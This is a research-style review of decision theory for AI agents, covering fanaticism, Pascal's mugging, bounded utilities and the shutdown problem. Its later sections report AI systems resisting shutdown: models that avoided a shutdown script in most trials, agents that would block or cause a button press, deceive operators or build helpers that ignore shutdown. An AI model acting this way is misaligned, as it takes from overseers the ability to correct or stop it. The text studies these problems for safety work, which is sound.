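Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity applies as much to unlikely payoffs as to certain ones, where refusing to risk a splendid outcome may seem reasonable. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the winning ticket in a raffle, which has a 10% chance of happening. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that a win saves 10,000 lives instead, with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. The next modification would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. If the ticket is drawn, each modification almost certainly multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, and at worst it saves one fewer. After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. But then at least one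 of the modifications was not an improvement, and it is hard to see which.

A timid agent also has to take account of things it can't affect. Suppose there is a small chance, p, that a distant galaxy contains a million good lives, whatever the agent does. The agent can do one of two things:

| | Probability p: distant galaxy inhabited | Probability q: distant galaxy empty | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
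| Option 1 | creates nothing here | creates a million lives here | creates nothing here |
| Option 2 | creates a million trillion lives here | creates nothing here | creates nothing here |

If p is a trillion times q, the second option creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. But the comparison changes when we count all the lives in the universe. Under the first option, the universe contains a million lives with probability p + q. Under the second, it contains far more lives with probability p, which is lower by about one part in a trillion. For some numbers of this kind, a timid theory implies that no increase in population makes up for the decrease in probability. The agent then picks the first option because of lives in a distant galaxy that neither option affects.

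Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, has a related argument about an agent that is unsure how good life was in ancient India. Suppose, for example, that the value of the past is measured in lives saved and may lie any distance above or below a central estimate, with each further unit of distance making a value one ten-millionth less likely. The agent can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. For any total up to the central estimate, saving one life reduces the chance of falling short by one part in ten million, while the gamble reduces it by one part in a million. The gamble also does better for every total above the estimate. It therefore gives a better chance of reaching every possible total, so it is the better option by stochastic dominance.

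An agent that rejects fanaticism might still prefer the certain life if it knew exactly how good the past was, no matter how good that turned out to be. In that case, it would choose the gamble now while knowing that it would choose the certain life whatever it learned about ancient India. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is better than choosing in this way.

However, fanatics violate the same principle. A fanatic with a St Petersburg ticket knows that, whatever it pays, they will want to trade the payoff for a fresh ticket, yet they have no reason to trade one ticket for another before the toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem doesn't depend on expected utility. Given some starting payoff, a fanatic can always find a second payoff so good that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for sure, then a third so good that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for sure,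 and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than every payoff it could yield.

So the principle that counts against a timid agent also counts against a fanatic. A fanatic could limit the principle to unknowns with finite expected values, which would keep the argument about ancient India and exclude the St Petersburg tickets. But the principle seemed attractive because it is odd to prefer one option while knowing that any further information would favour another, and this seems just as odd when the expected value is infinite.

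### Pascal's mugging

The devil in the story honours the trades, but the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging*, a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, only has to talk. He has no weapon, and he asks Pascal for his wallet in return for the promise of an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but for any small probability that the mugger is honest, some reward is large enough to make paying worthwhile.

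Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, treats this as a security flaw in artificial agents. Suppose an act costs the agent a utility of C, and someone promises a reward of R for doing it. If the agent gives the promise a probability of p, the expected gain is

p × R − C,

which is above zero whenever R is larger than C/p. If the paperclip machine gives a promise a one-in-a-trillion chance and the price is 100 paperclips, a promise of more than 10¹⁴ paperclips is enough. The mugger needs no paperclips to make the offer. By attaching a promise to whichever option the machine likes less, the mugger can reverse any of its preferences, and so take control of what it does.

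The formula leaves out how much more likely the reward is if the machine pays than if it refuses, and the decision should depend on that difference. The machine might assign the same probability to the mugger keeping the promise as to the mugger testing it and rewarding only those who refuse, in which case the two possibilities cancel. An exact balance would be a coincidence, since the mugger did say that paying would earn the reward. But the machine has to estimate a difference between two tiny probabilities, and the promise is very little evidence of how large that difference is.

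The machine could also trust larger promises less. If its probability for a promise of R paperclips is never more than 10/R, then no promise is worth more than 10 paperclips to it, and it keeps its 100. This stops the mugger but makes the machine's beliefs depend on the size of the stakes, which Hájek found objectionable in the St Petersburg game. De Blanc's theorems also show that an agent with an open-minded prior can't discount every hypothesis it considers in this way.

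### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler defence is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends a version of it, which he calls *Nicolausian discounting*. An agent that ignores anything less likely than one in a million turns down the mugger, the long-shot device and the devil's later tickets.

In its basic form, the rule fails when every outcome is unlikely. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the threshold, but one of them will win. Razdan reports that Nicholas Smith answers this by letting the threshold vary and never setting it above the probability of the most likely outcome. This doesn't work when the possible outcomes form a continuous range. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a person who will live for a random time between zero and one year, where every exact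 length has a probability of zero.

The rule also depends on how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years. Described that way, the outcome's probability is far above the threshold. But ten happy years could go in countless ways, each with a tiny probability. If the agent lists them separately, it ignores all of them and sees no value in the offer.

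Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with *tail discounting*, in which the agent ignores extreme outcomes instead of unlikely ones. The agent sorts the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst one-millionth and the best one-millionth of the probability, and takes the expected value of the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. How the agent describes the ten happy years no longer matters, and the rule still allows the harmless form of acting on a small chance. A machine that gives its press a one-in-a-billion chance of working finds all its options tied on normal outcomes, so it breaks the tie by trying to make 100 paperclips.

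But any threshold has strange effects near it. With tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a per cent. Just above the threshold, the agent is still fanatical. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, the agent gives up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff, so the devil's offers still work if they stop before the probability falls below the threshold.

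A threshold also lets someone exploit the agent in small steps. Suppose the paperclip machine ignores chances below one in a million, and a trader offers it one paperclip for taking a one-in-two-million risk of losing a billion. The expected loss is 500 paperclips, but the machine ignores the risk and accepts. After two million such trades, it will have gained two million paperclips and run a 63% risk of losing a billion at least once. If the machine had considered all the trades together, it would have refused. So it needs a rule about which choices to group together, and the theory doesn't provide one.

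The choice of threshold may also seem arbitrary. Razdan proposes basing it on the agent's own reliability. Every physical agent has some chance of a serious malfunction in its reasoning or its sensors, perhaps one in ten billion for a well-built machine. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, Razdan argues, then a malfunction better explains any evidence for it. No evidence could make the hypothesis credible, so the agent may ignore it.

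This argument proves too much, because evidence can raise a hypothesis from far below the threshold to near-certainty. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, far below any machine's error rate. Yet a machine that looks through the pack can be confident of the order it sees, because a malfunction, though possible, is very unlikely to have produced that exact reading.

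Ross's reasoning raises a second difficulty for Razdan. If a malfunction would make the results of the agent's choice unpredictable, the options are equally good on that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The choice then depends only on the remote hypothesis, even if a malfunction is a thousand times more likely. Razdan is right that an agent should suspect an error when it finds itself acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance, and it should then recheck its estimate, but this doesn't show that the correct estimate is zero.

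*Pascal's wager revisited* (Jordan, 1998) suggests a threshold based on evidence. If a possibility has nothing in its favour beyond being logically possible, such as a god who rewards only atheists, a person may give it a probability of zero. This rule excludes many invented hypotheses, but it doesn't exclude the mugger's claim, since his promise is at least weak evidence for it, or a physical theory that most experts reject.

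### Any credence in fanaticism

An agent may adopt a timid theory, such as one with a bounded utility function, and still be unsure that the theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that this doubt can bring fanaticism back. They assume that the agent and every theory it considers rank gambles by expected utility. They also assume that the agent prefers one option to another when every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a positively weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the agent is reckless.

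For example, suppose an agent gives 99.9% weight to a theory on which no outcome is worth more than 1,000, and 0.1% to a theory on which every paperclip is worth 1. If it then hears of a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ paperclips, the second theory contributes 0.001 × 10¹⁸, or 10¹⁵, to the value of this gamble. Nothing under the first theory can outweigh that, so the agent behaves like a fanatic even though it is almost sure that fanaticism is wrong.

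One way to prevent this is to act only on the theory one thinks most likely, a policy Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend as "My Favourite Theory". The agent in the example would then turn down the gamble. But under the same policy, a person who is 99.9% sure that all acts are equally worth doing would have no reason to save a life.

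## Specifying objectives that stay sensitive to actions

Designers can't control what a machine comes to believe about the universe, but they can choose what its objective counts. Limits on utility, time or place each prevent some beliefs from making all actions equally good, but each also changes how the machine acts when it holds ordinary beliefs. Designers have also tried to make one part of an objective insensitive to the machine's actions on purpose, because a machine that gains nothing by staying switched on has no reason to resist shutdown.

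### A cap on utility

Suppose the paperclip machine's utility is

U(N) = 1 − exp(−N/K),

where N is the number of paperclips in existence and K is 10¹². The first trillion paperclips bring utility to 0.63 and five trillion bring it to 0.99, but no number brings it above 1. Expected utilities therefore can't diverge as they do in de Blanc's theorems.

These objectives can still become almost flat. When the universe holds N paperclips, an extra one adds about exp(−N/K)/K. With K = 10¹², this is 10⁻¹² in an empty universe, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times that in a universe that already holds 10¹⁴ paperclips. If the machine assigns 99% probability to the universe holding 10¹⁴ paperclips and 1% to it holding none, an extra paperclip counts about 3 × 10⁴¹ times as much under the 1% hypothesis, even after weighting by probability.

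This matters when the two hypotheses favour different acts. A universe full of paperclips has wire merchants, so a trip to the market lets the machine make 1,000 more. An empty universe has no market, so the trip yields nothing. Drawing wire by hand yields one paperclip either way. A machine that simply counts paperclips expects 990 from the trip, so it goes to market. The capped machine draws wire by hand, although it is 99% sure the market exists.

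This curve causes no trouble if the results of the machine's acts don't depend on how many paperclips already exist. Because exp(−(N + x)/K) equals exp(−N/K) × exp(−x/K), the existing paperclips scale the stakes of every option by the same factor and don't change how the options rank. Most other caps lack this property. With the gentler curve N/(N + K), an extra paperclip in the full universe is worth about a ten-thousandth of one in the empty universe, so the machine does go to market, but its attitude to gambles depends on paperclips that it can't affect.

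If the machine is certain that infinitely many paperclips exist, its capped utility U is 1 whatever it does, so its options still tie. If it only suspects this, the cap helps a great deal, because the machine acts on the possibility that the universe is finite. A cap doesn't help with endless time, since a machine that expects to make a paperclip every tenth day forever already expects a utility of 1 and can't gain by working daily. It also doesn't help if the machine subtracts infinitely many staples from infinitely many paperclips, because a function of an undefined total is also undefined. Capping paperclips and staples separately gives a defined value, 1 − 1 = 0, but it is the same for every option, so the options tie.

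A lower K protects the machine better against the mugger but makes it more cautious about ordinary gambles. Starting from an empty universe, 100 paperclips are worth about 100/K, while a promise with probability p is worth at most p, however many paperclips the mugger names. If the machine sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest, it keeps its 100 paperclips with K = 10¹², but with K = 10²⁰ a large enough promise persuades it to hand them over. With K = 10¹², it also prefers a certain trillion paperclips to a 60% chance of any larger number. Rounding sets a practical limit too, because at this K a computer using standard precision stores U as exactly 1 once there are more than about 37 trillion paperclips.

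Ord objects that bounded utility and discounting change how we rank finite options in order to solve a technical problem about infinite ones. He calls this premature because richer arithmetic, such as the hyperreals, can solve the problem directly. The objection is good if infinite totals are the only worry. It is weaker if the designer also wants to keep tiny chances of huge payoffs from determining what the machine does, since hyperreal arithmetic gives those chances their full weight.

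### Discounting and deadlines

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an event 1,000 days away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The machine would therefore accept 50 extra paperclips today in return for losing a million 1,000 days from now, because the million count as only about 43. If it produces paperclips at a steady rate, everything it makes from day 1,000 onward accounts for about 0.004% of the total discounted value. A factor of 0.99999 would make the machine less short-sighted, since an event's weight would take about 190 years to halve.

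The discount factor applies to each step, so how much it discounts over a given period depends on how long a step lasts. If engineers upgrade the machine to decide once a second and leave the factor at 0.99, the same 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes.

Discounting makes the total of an endless stream of bounded rewards finite, but it doesn't help if an infinite number of paperclips exist today. It can also fail if output grows. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 and growth of 2% a day, each day's discounted output is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, times the previous day's, so the total is infinite.

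A deadline gives full weight to every paperclip made until a certain date and none to those made afterwards. Like discounting with bounded rewards, it meets the continuity condition that rules out endless postponement. Wyeth and Hutter generally recommend that preferences concern events at finite times, because there is often no optimal policy for bringing about an event if only an infinite history can determine whether it occurs. Capping utility isn't enough to prevent endless postponement, since the agent that never presses its button already has a utility between 0 and 1.

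Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, mention a proposal by Dalrymple to use time-bounded utility functions so that an agent prefers to shut down after a while. A deadline alone doesn't create that preference, because working and stopping are equally good once the deadline has passed. The agent may not even become indifferent, since a paperclip-making agent that assigns even a one-in-a-million chance to its clock being fast will keep making paperclips as if the deadline had not passed.

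A small penalty for each day of work solves this. Suppose a day's work produces 100 paperclips and the penalty is equivalent to 0.001 of a paperclip. The machine then stops once it assigns a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 to the deadline still being ahead.

### Drawing a boundary

A designer can also limit the objective to paperclips within, say, 1,000 kilometres of the factory, much like Knutzen's value "around here". Paperclips farther away then don't affect the objective, and neither do the distant copies of the agent that give evidential decision theory its infinite stakes.

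The machine will take the boundary literally. Bringing in a paperclip from outside will raise its score as much as making one, and harm outside the boundary won't lower its score. Counting only paperclips that the machine itself makes removes the incentive to bring them in but rewards pointless work, since the machine can melt down 100 paperclips and remake them ten times for a score of 1,000. The designer must also decide whether to count paperclips made by a second machine that the first one built. Counting them extends the objective as far as the machine's influence, while excluding them gives the machine no reason to delegate.

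Someone has to set the boundary. If it encloses everything the machine can affect, the machine can enlarge it by building faster rockets, and according to the ripple argument it already encloses infinitely many places. If operators can redraw it, the machine has a reason to persuade or deceive them into enlarging it, because a larger region can hold more paperclips. A boundary fixed in the code avoids both problems but doesn't move with the factory.

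A fixed boundary also has to correspond to something in the machine's model of the world. Suppose the code refers to "the factory in Sheffield", and the machine concludes that an infinite universe contains infinitely many Sheffields with such a factory. The description then fits infinitely many regions, and the total is infinite again. The machine could identify the Sheffield the designer meant as the one where its camera is, but then carrying the camera to a warehouse full of paperclips would move the region there. A more radical change to the model, such as a new physics without distances, might leave "1,000 kilometres" with no meaning, and the objective would then be undefined until someone reinterpreted it.

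A boundary also doesn't limit how many paperclips the machine could fit inside it if a speculative theory were true. A designer who wants to prevent fanaticism therefore needs a cap as well.

### A default for ties and missing values

When expected utility does not determine a choice, a program can fall back on a preset default, such as stopping work or asking a person. Infinite and undefined scores are easy to detect, but if they trigger the default, a machine that counts every paperclip and gives any probability to an infinite universe would use it for every choice. Exact ties between finite scores are much rarer, and a machine that is only 99.9% sure it is powerless would never use a default that only such ties trigger.

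The designer could trigger the default whenever the best and worst options differ by less than some amount. But adding a terrible option, such as wrecking the factory, would widen the gap and switch the default off. A better rule is to use the default unless the best option beats it by some margin. However, with a margin of five paperclips, a machine that decides about one paperclip at a time would never make any.

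The default also has to be safe whenever the program uses it. Stopping is safe for an idle wire press, but not for a truck on a motorway or a crane holding a crate above a walkway. For the crane, a suitable default is a short policy, such as lowering the crate onto clear ground and then stopping. Even that fails if the crane has already moved the crate somewhere with no clear ground.

So before the default is needed, the designer has to limit the machine to actions that would leave the default safe. A separate test must enforce this limit, because by then the machine's objective may no longer rank any action above another. The limit reduces performance somewhat, much as a driver who must always be able to stop within the distance they can see has to go slowly in fog.

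A machine that asks a person what to do still needs a default, because it has to do something while it waits for the answer. People also can't answer very often. A machine that makes one decision a second, and assigns no value to any of its options, would send 86,400 questions a day.

A machine may also care whether the fallback is used. If it expects to make 100 paperclips when it decides for itself and none when a person decides, it has a reason to avoid situations where it must ask. The same problem arises with an off switch.

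### Making the agent indifferent to its off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study an agent that acts once, learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent gets utility from its ordinary goal unless the programmers press the button, in which case it gets a fixed utility, c, for shutting down. They want the agent to shut down when told to, to neither prevent the programmers from pressing the button nor cause them to press it, and to build only machines that also obey. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

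Suppose the paperclip machine will make 100 paperclips if nobody presses the button, and gives a press a 50% chance. At a cost of 10 paperclips, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

| Utility of shutting down, c | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

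With c = 0 the machine tries to prevent the press, and with c = 200 it tries to cause one. It leaves the button alone only if c is between 77.5 and 102.5. If the machine loses one paperclip by interfering instead of 10, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent has a reason to accept a loss to prevent a press if c is too low, and to cause one if c is too high. Setting c too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

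They also reject the simpler idea of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of interference that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

The safe value of c equals what the agent would get if nobody pressed the button, and that amount changes as the agent's prospects change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a correction that changes with it. In its example, an AI sits on explosives that a random event, such as a quantum measurement, may set off. For each history up to the event, let U₀ be the AI's expected utility if the event doesn't trigger the explosives and U₁ its expected utility if it does. The correction adds U₀ − U₁ to the utility of every outcome in which the event triggers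 them. If the AI expects 100 paperclips without the explosion and none with it, each of those outcomes gains 100. If it finds more wire and expects 300 without the explosion, each gains 300.

Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event then don't depend on the event's probability. An AI that planned to turn against people would have no reason to seize the detonator first. The correction works for any utility function, so nobody needs to understand the AI's goals to apply it.

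The indifference ends once the event has happened. The correction adds the same amount to every outcome that follows a given history and the triggering result, so it doesn't change how the AI ranks those outcomes. An AI that noticed the signal in time would still prefer to cut the wire to the explosives. A shutdown button therefore also needs a separate utility function that favours shutting down after a press, which Soares and colleagues provide.

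Before the event, the corrected AI's expected utility is U₀, so it plans as if the explosives will never go off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's later result that indifference is equivalent, in a certain sense, to "ignorance", which means building an agent to act as if some event were certain not to happen.

The main objection to indifference is that an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent expects at the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it can put the button's parts to slightly better use, as a paperclip machine could by melting them down to make one more paperclip.

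*Human Control* (2023) adds that indifferent agents don't prepare for a shutdown instruction, and may therefore build helpers that ignore it. Its proof that indifference works requires further assumptions, including that the agent can still obey the instruction no matter what it did earlier. Armstrong also warns that the correction may involve dividing zero by zero if the AI becomes certain of the result in advance, and that a self-improving AI might undermine it.

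Another approach is to have the agent treat a shutdown command as evidence that continuing would be bad, which keeps shutdown relevant to its objective. This works only if the agent trusts the person's judgment enough. Suppose the agent believes its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, while shutting down is worth 0. Acting regardless has an expected value of 80. Letting a person decide has an expected value of 90 if the person is always right, but only 70 if the person is wrong one time in five. In that second case, the agent ignores the command.

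### Preferences that leave shutdown out

Armstrong's correction makes shutting down and continuing exactly equal in value, so any error in the calculation gives the agent a preference between them. Elliott Thornley proposes making them incomparable instead. In the version that Cullen and colleagues test, the agent has *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-day trajectory to another, but has no preference between a ten-day trajectory and a twenty-day one, however many paperclips it makes in each.

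Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent that can collect 2 coins in a short life or 4 in a long one therefore sometimes chooses the short life and sometimes the long one. It would still choose both ways if the long life offered 40 coins, so the two lives are incomparable by the sweetening test.

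Outside such simple settings, an agent can't pick the length of its life, only change the odds. Thornley shows that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. For options that leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses the option X with the highest value of

Σ u(X | l),

where u(X | l) is the utility of X if the agent's life has length l. Unlike ordinary expected utility, this sum leaves out the probability of each length. The agent therefore acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. This is the insensitivity that earlier cases produced by accident, but here it is deliberate and applies only to the timing of shutdown.

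In one of the test questions, an AI has a 65% chance of being shut down early and a 35% chance of being shut down late. Its work will score 3 if it is shut down early and 9 if it is shut down late. It can spend time on a script that manages its own running, which cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an expected-score maximizer writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score for both shutdown times.

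### Training for neutrality

To train agents in this way, researchers have them repeat the same task without any memory of earlier attempts. On attempt i, the reward for a score of c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the best possible score for the chosen length, and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the long one again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so its best policy is to choose between them at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage that the long length would otherwise have.

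Thornley et al. first showed in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that this works for simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks in grids they had not seen before. An October 2026 update of the first paper reports that these agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with a conventional reward. The update suggests that the randomness prevents overfitting, so the agents rely less on details of the training grids.

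The update also replaces the earlier results for language models, which depended partly on the order of the answer options. The researchers trained four small open models on descriptions of tasks with different shutdown times, then asked them questions like the one about the script. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted a loss to influence shutdown. In the low-gain questions, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

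| Model | Main test, conventional reward | Main test, neutrality training | Low gain, conventional reward | Low gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training clearly has an effect, but all four models still gave up score to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. Random answering doesn't explain the whole effect, because it would only push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that on the low-gain questions. The trained models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the score for one of the shutdown times and lowered neither, as Neutrality requires. But all these questions only describe a shutdown, so they don't show what a model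 would do during real work.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they will be richer if they don't, whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores its influence on how long it lives and does its best for each possible length of life. If a short life offers one coin and a long one offers 1,000, an agent that takes each half the time averages about 500, and the loss grows without limit as the long life improves.

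Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness is relative to the chosen length and differs from the total number of coins an agent collects. Thorstad's example also involves an agent that can choose its length outright. An agent that can only change the odds of each length doesn't have to choose randomly between lengths, but it still gives up some performance.

Suppose the paperclip machine will make 50 paperclips if it is shut down at noon and 100 if it runs until evening. Filing a safety report would lower its chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%, but it would then make 49 or 99 paperclips instead. Filing raises its expected output from 55 to 94, but a neutral machine doesn't file, because it would make one fewer paperclip whether or not it was shut down. It would also steal wire to make one extra paperclip, even if the theft made shutdown almost certain. Its operators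 could then shut it down and retrain it, which is the purpose of the design, but they would have to do so more often than with a machine that cared about staying in use.

Like indifference, neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create helpers. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one reply concedes that POST gives no guarantee against an agent creating other agents if doing so helps at every possible trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

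### Models that nobody gave a utility function

Current AI models have no line of code where a designer could cap utility or change a discount factor. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train frontier systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Training scores are usually bounded and concern a single task, so developers already apply caps, deadlines and local scope to the training signal. But a model that learned from scores between 0 and 10 needn't behave like an agent with bounded utility.

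How a model behaves in new situations therefore depends on how it generalizes. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a reward function favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces a new function that fits the training just as well. The new function favours staying on if the agent discounts the future only slightly. If there are many such states, most of the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on. Thorstad replies that models generalize from similar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

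The experiments Thorstad reviews don't settle how serious the problem is. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in all three models tested. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the behaviour, and notes that no model in these tests was about to cause serious harm.

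Thorstad also argues that an agent's preferences can change when it receives a request. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when its owner says so. An AI that cares about what people want may likewise prefer to keep running, then prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. If training reliably produces that response, developers don't need to make models neutral about shutdown. Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard in case training doesn't reliably produce it.

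Fallbacks apply most directly to current models because developers can build them into the software around a model. That software can require a person's approval before the model spends money or deletes files, whatever the model's preferences are. Developers still have to make sure that waiting for approval is safe.

The table below compares the main designs for an agent that has an explicit objective. Each column changes one thing about a machine that otherwise counts every paperclip.

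| The machine's belief | Cap on total utility | Discounting | Only a region, until a date | Default for ties and missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that infinitely many paperclips exist elsewhere | options tie | options tie | ranks options | always uses default |
| Gives this a 1% chance | acts on the other 99% | options tie | ranks options | always uses default |
| Certain of infinitely many paperclips and, counted as losses, staples elsewhere | no value | no value | ranks options | always uses default |
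| Will make paperclips forever, fast or slowly | fast and slow tie | prefers fast, neglects the far future | prefers fast until the date | always uses default |
| Tiny chance of an enormous finite payoff | limits its weight | helps only if it comes late | helps only if it falls outside | default not triggered |
| 99.9% sure its press is disconnected | acts on the other 0.1% | acts on the other 0.1% | acts on the other 0.1% | default not triggered |
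| Certain its press is disconnected | options tie | options tie | options tie | always uses default |
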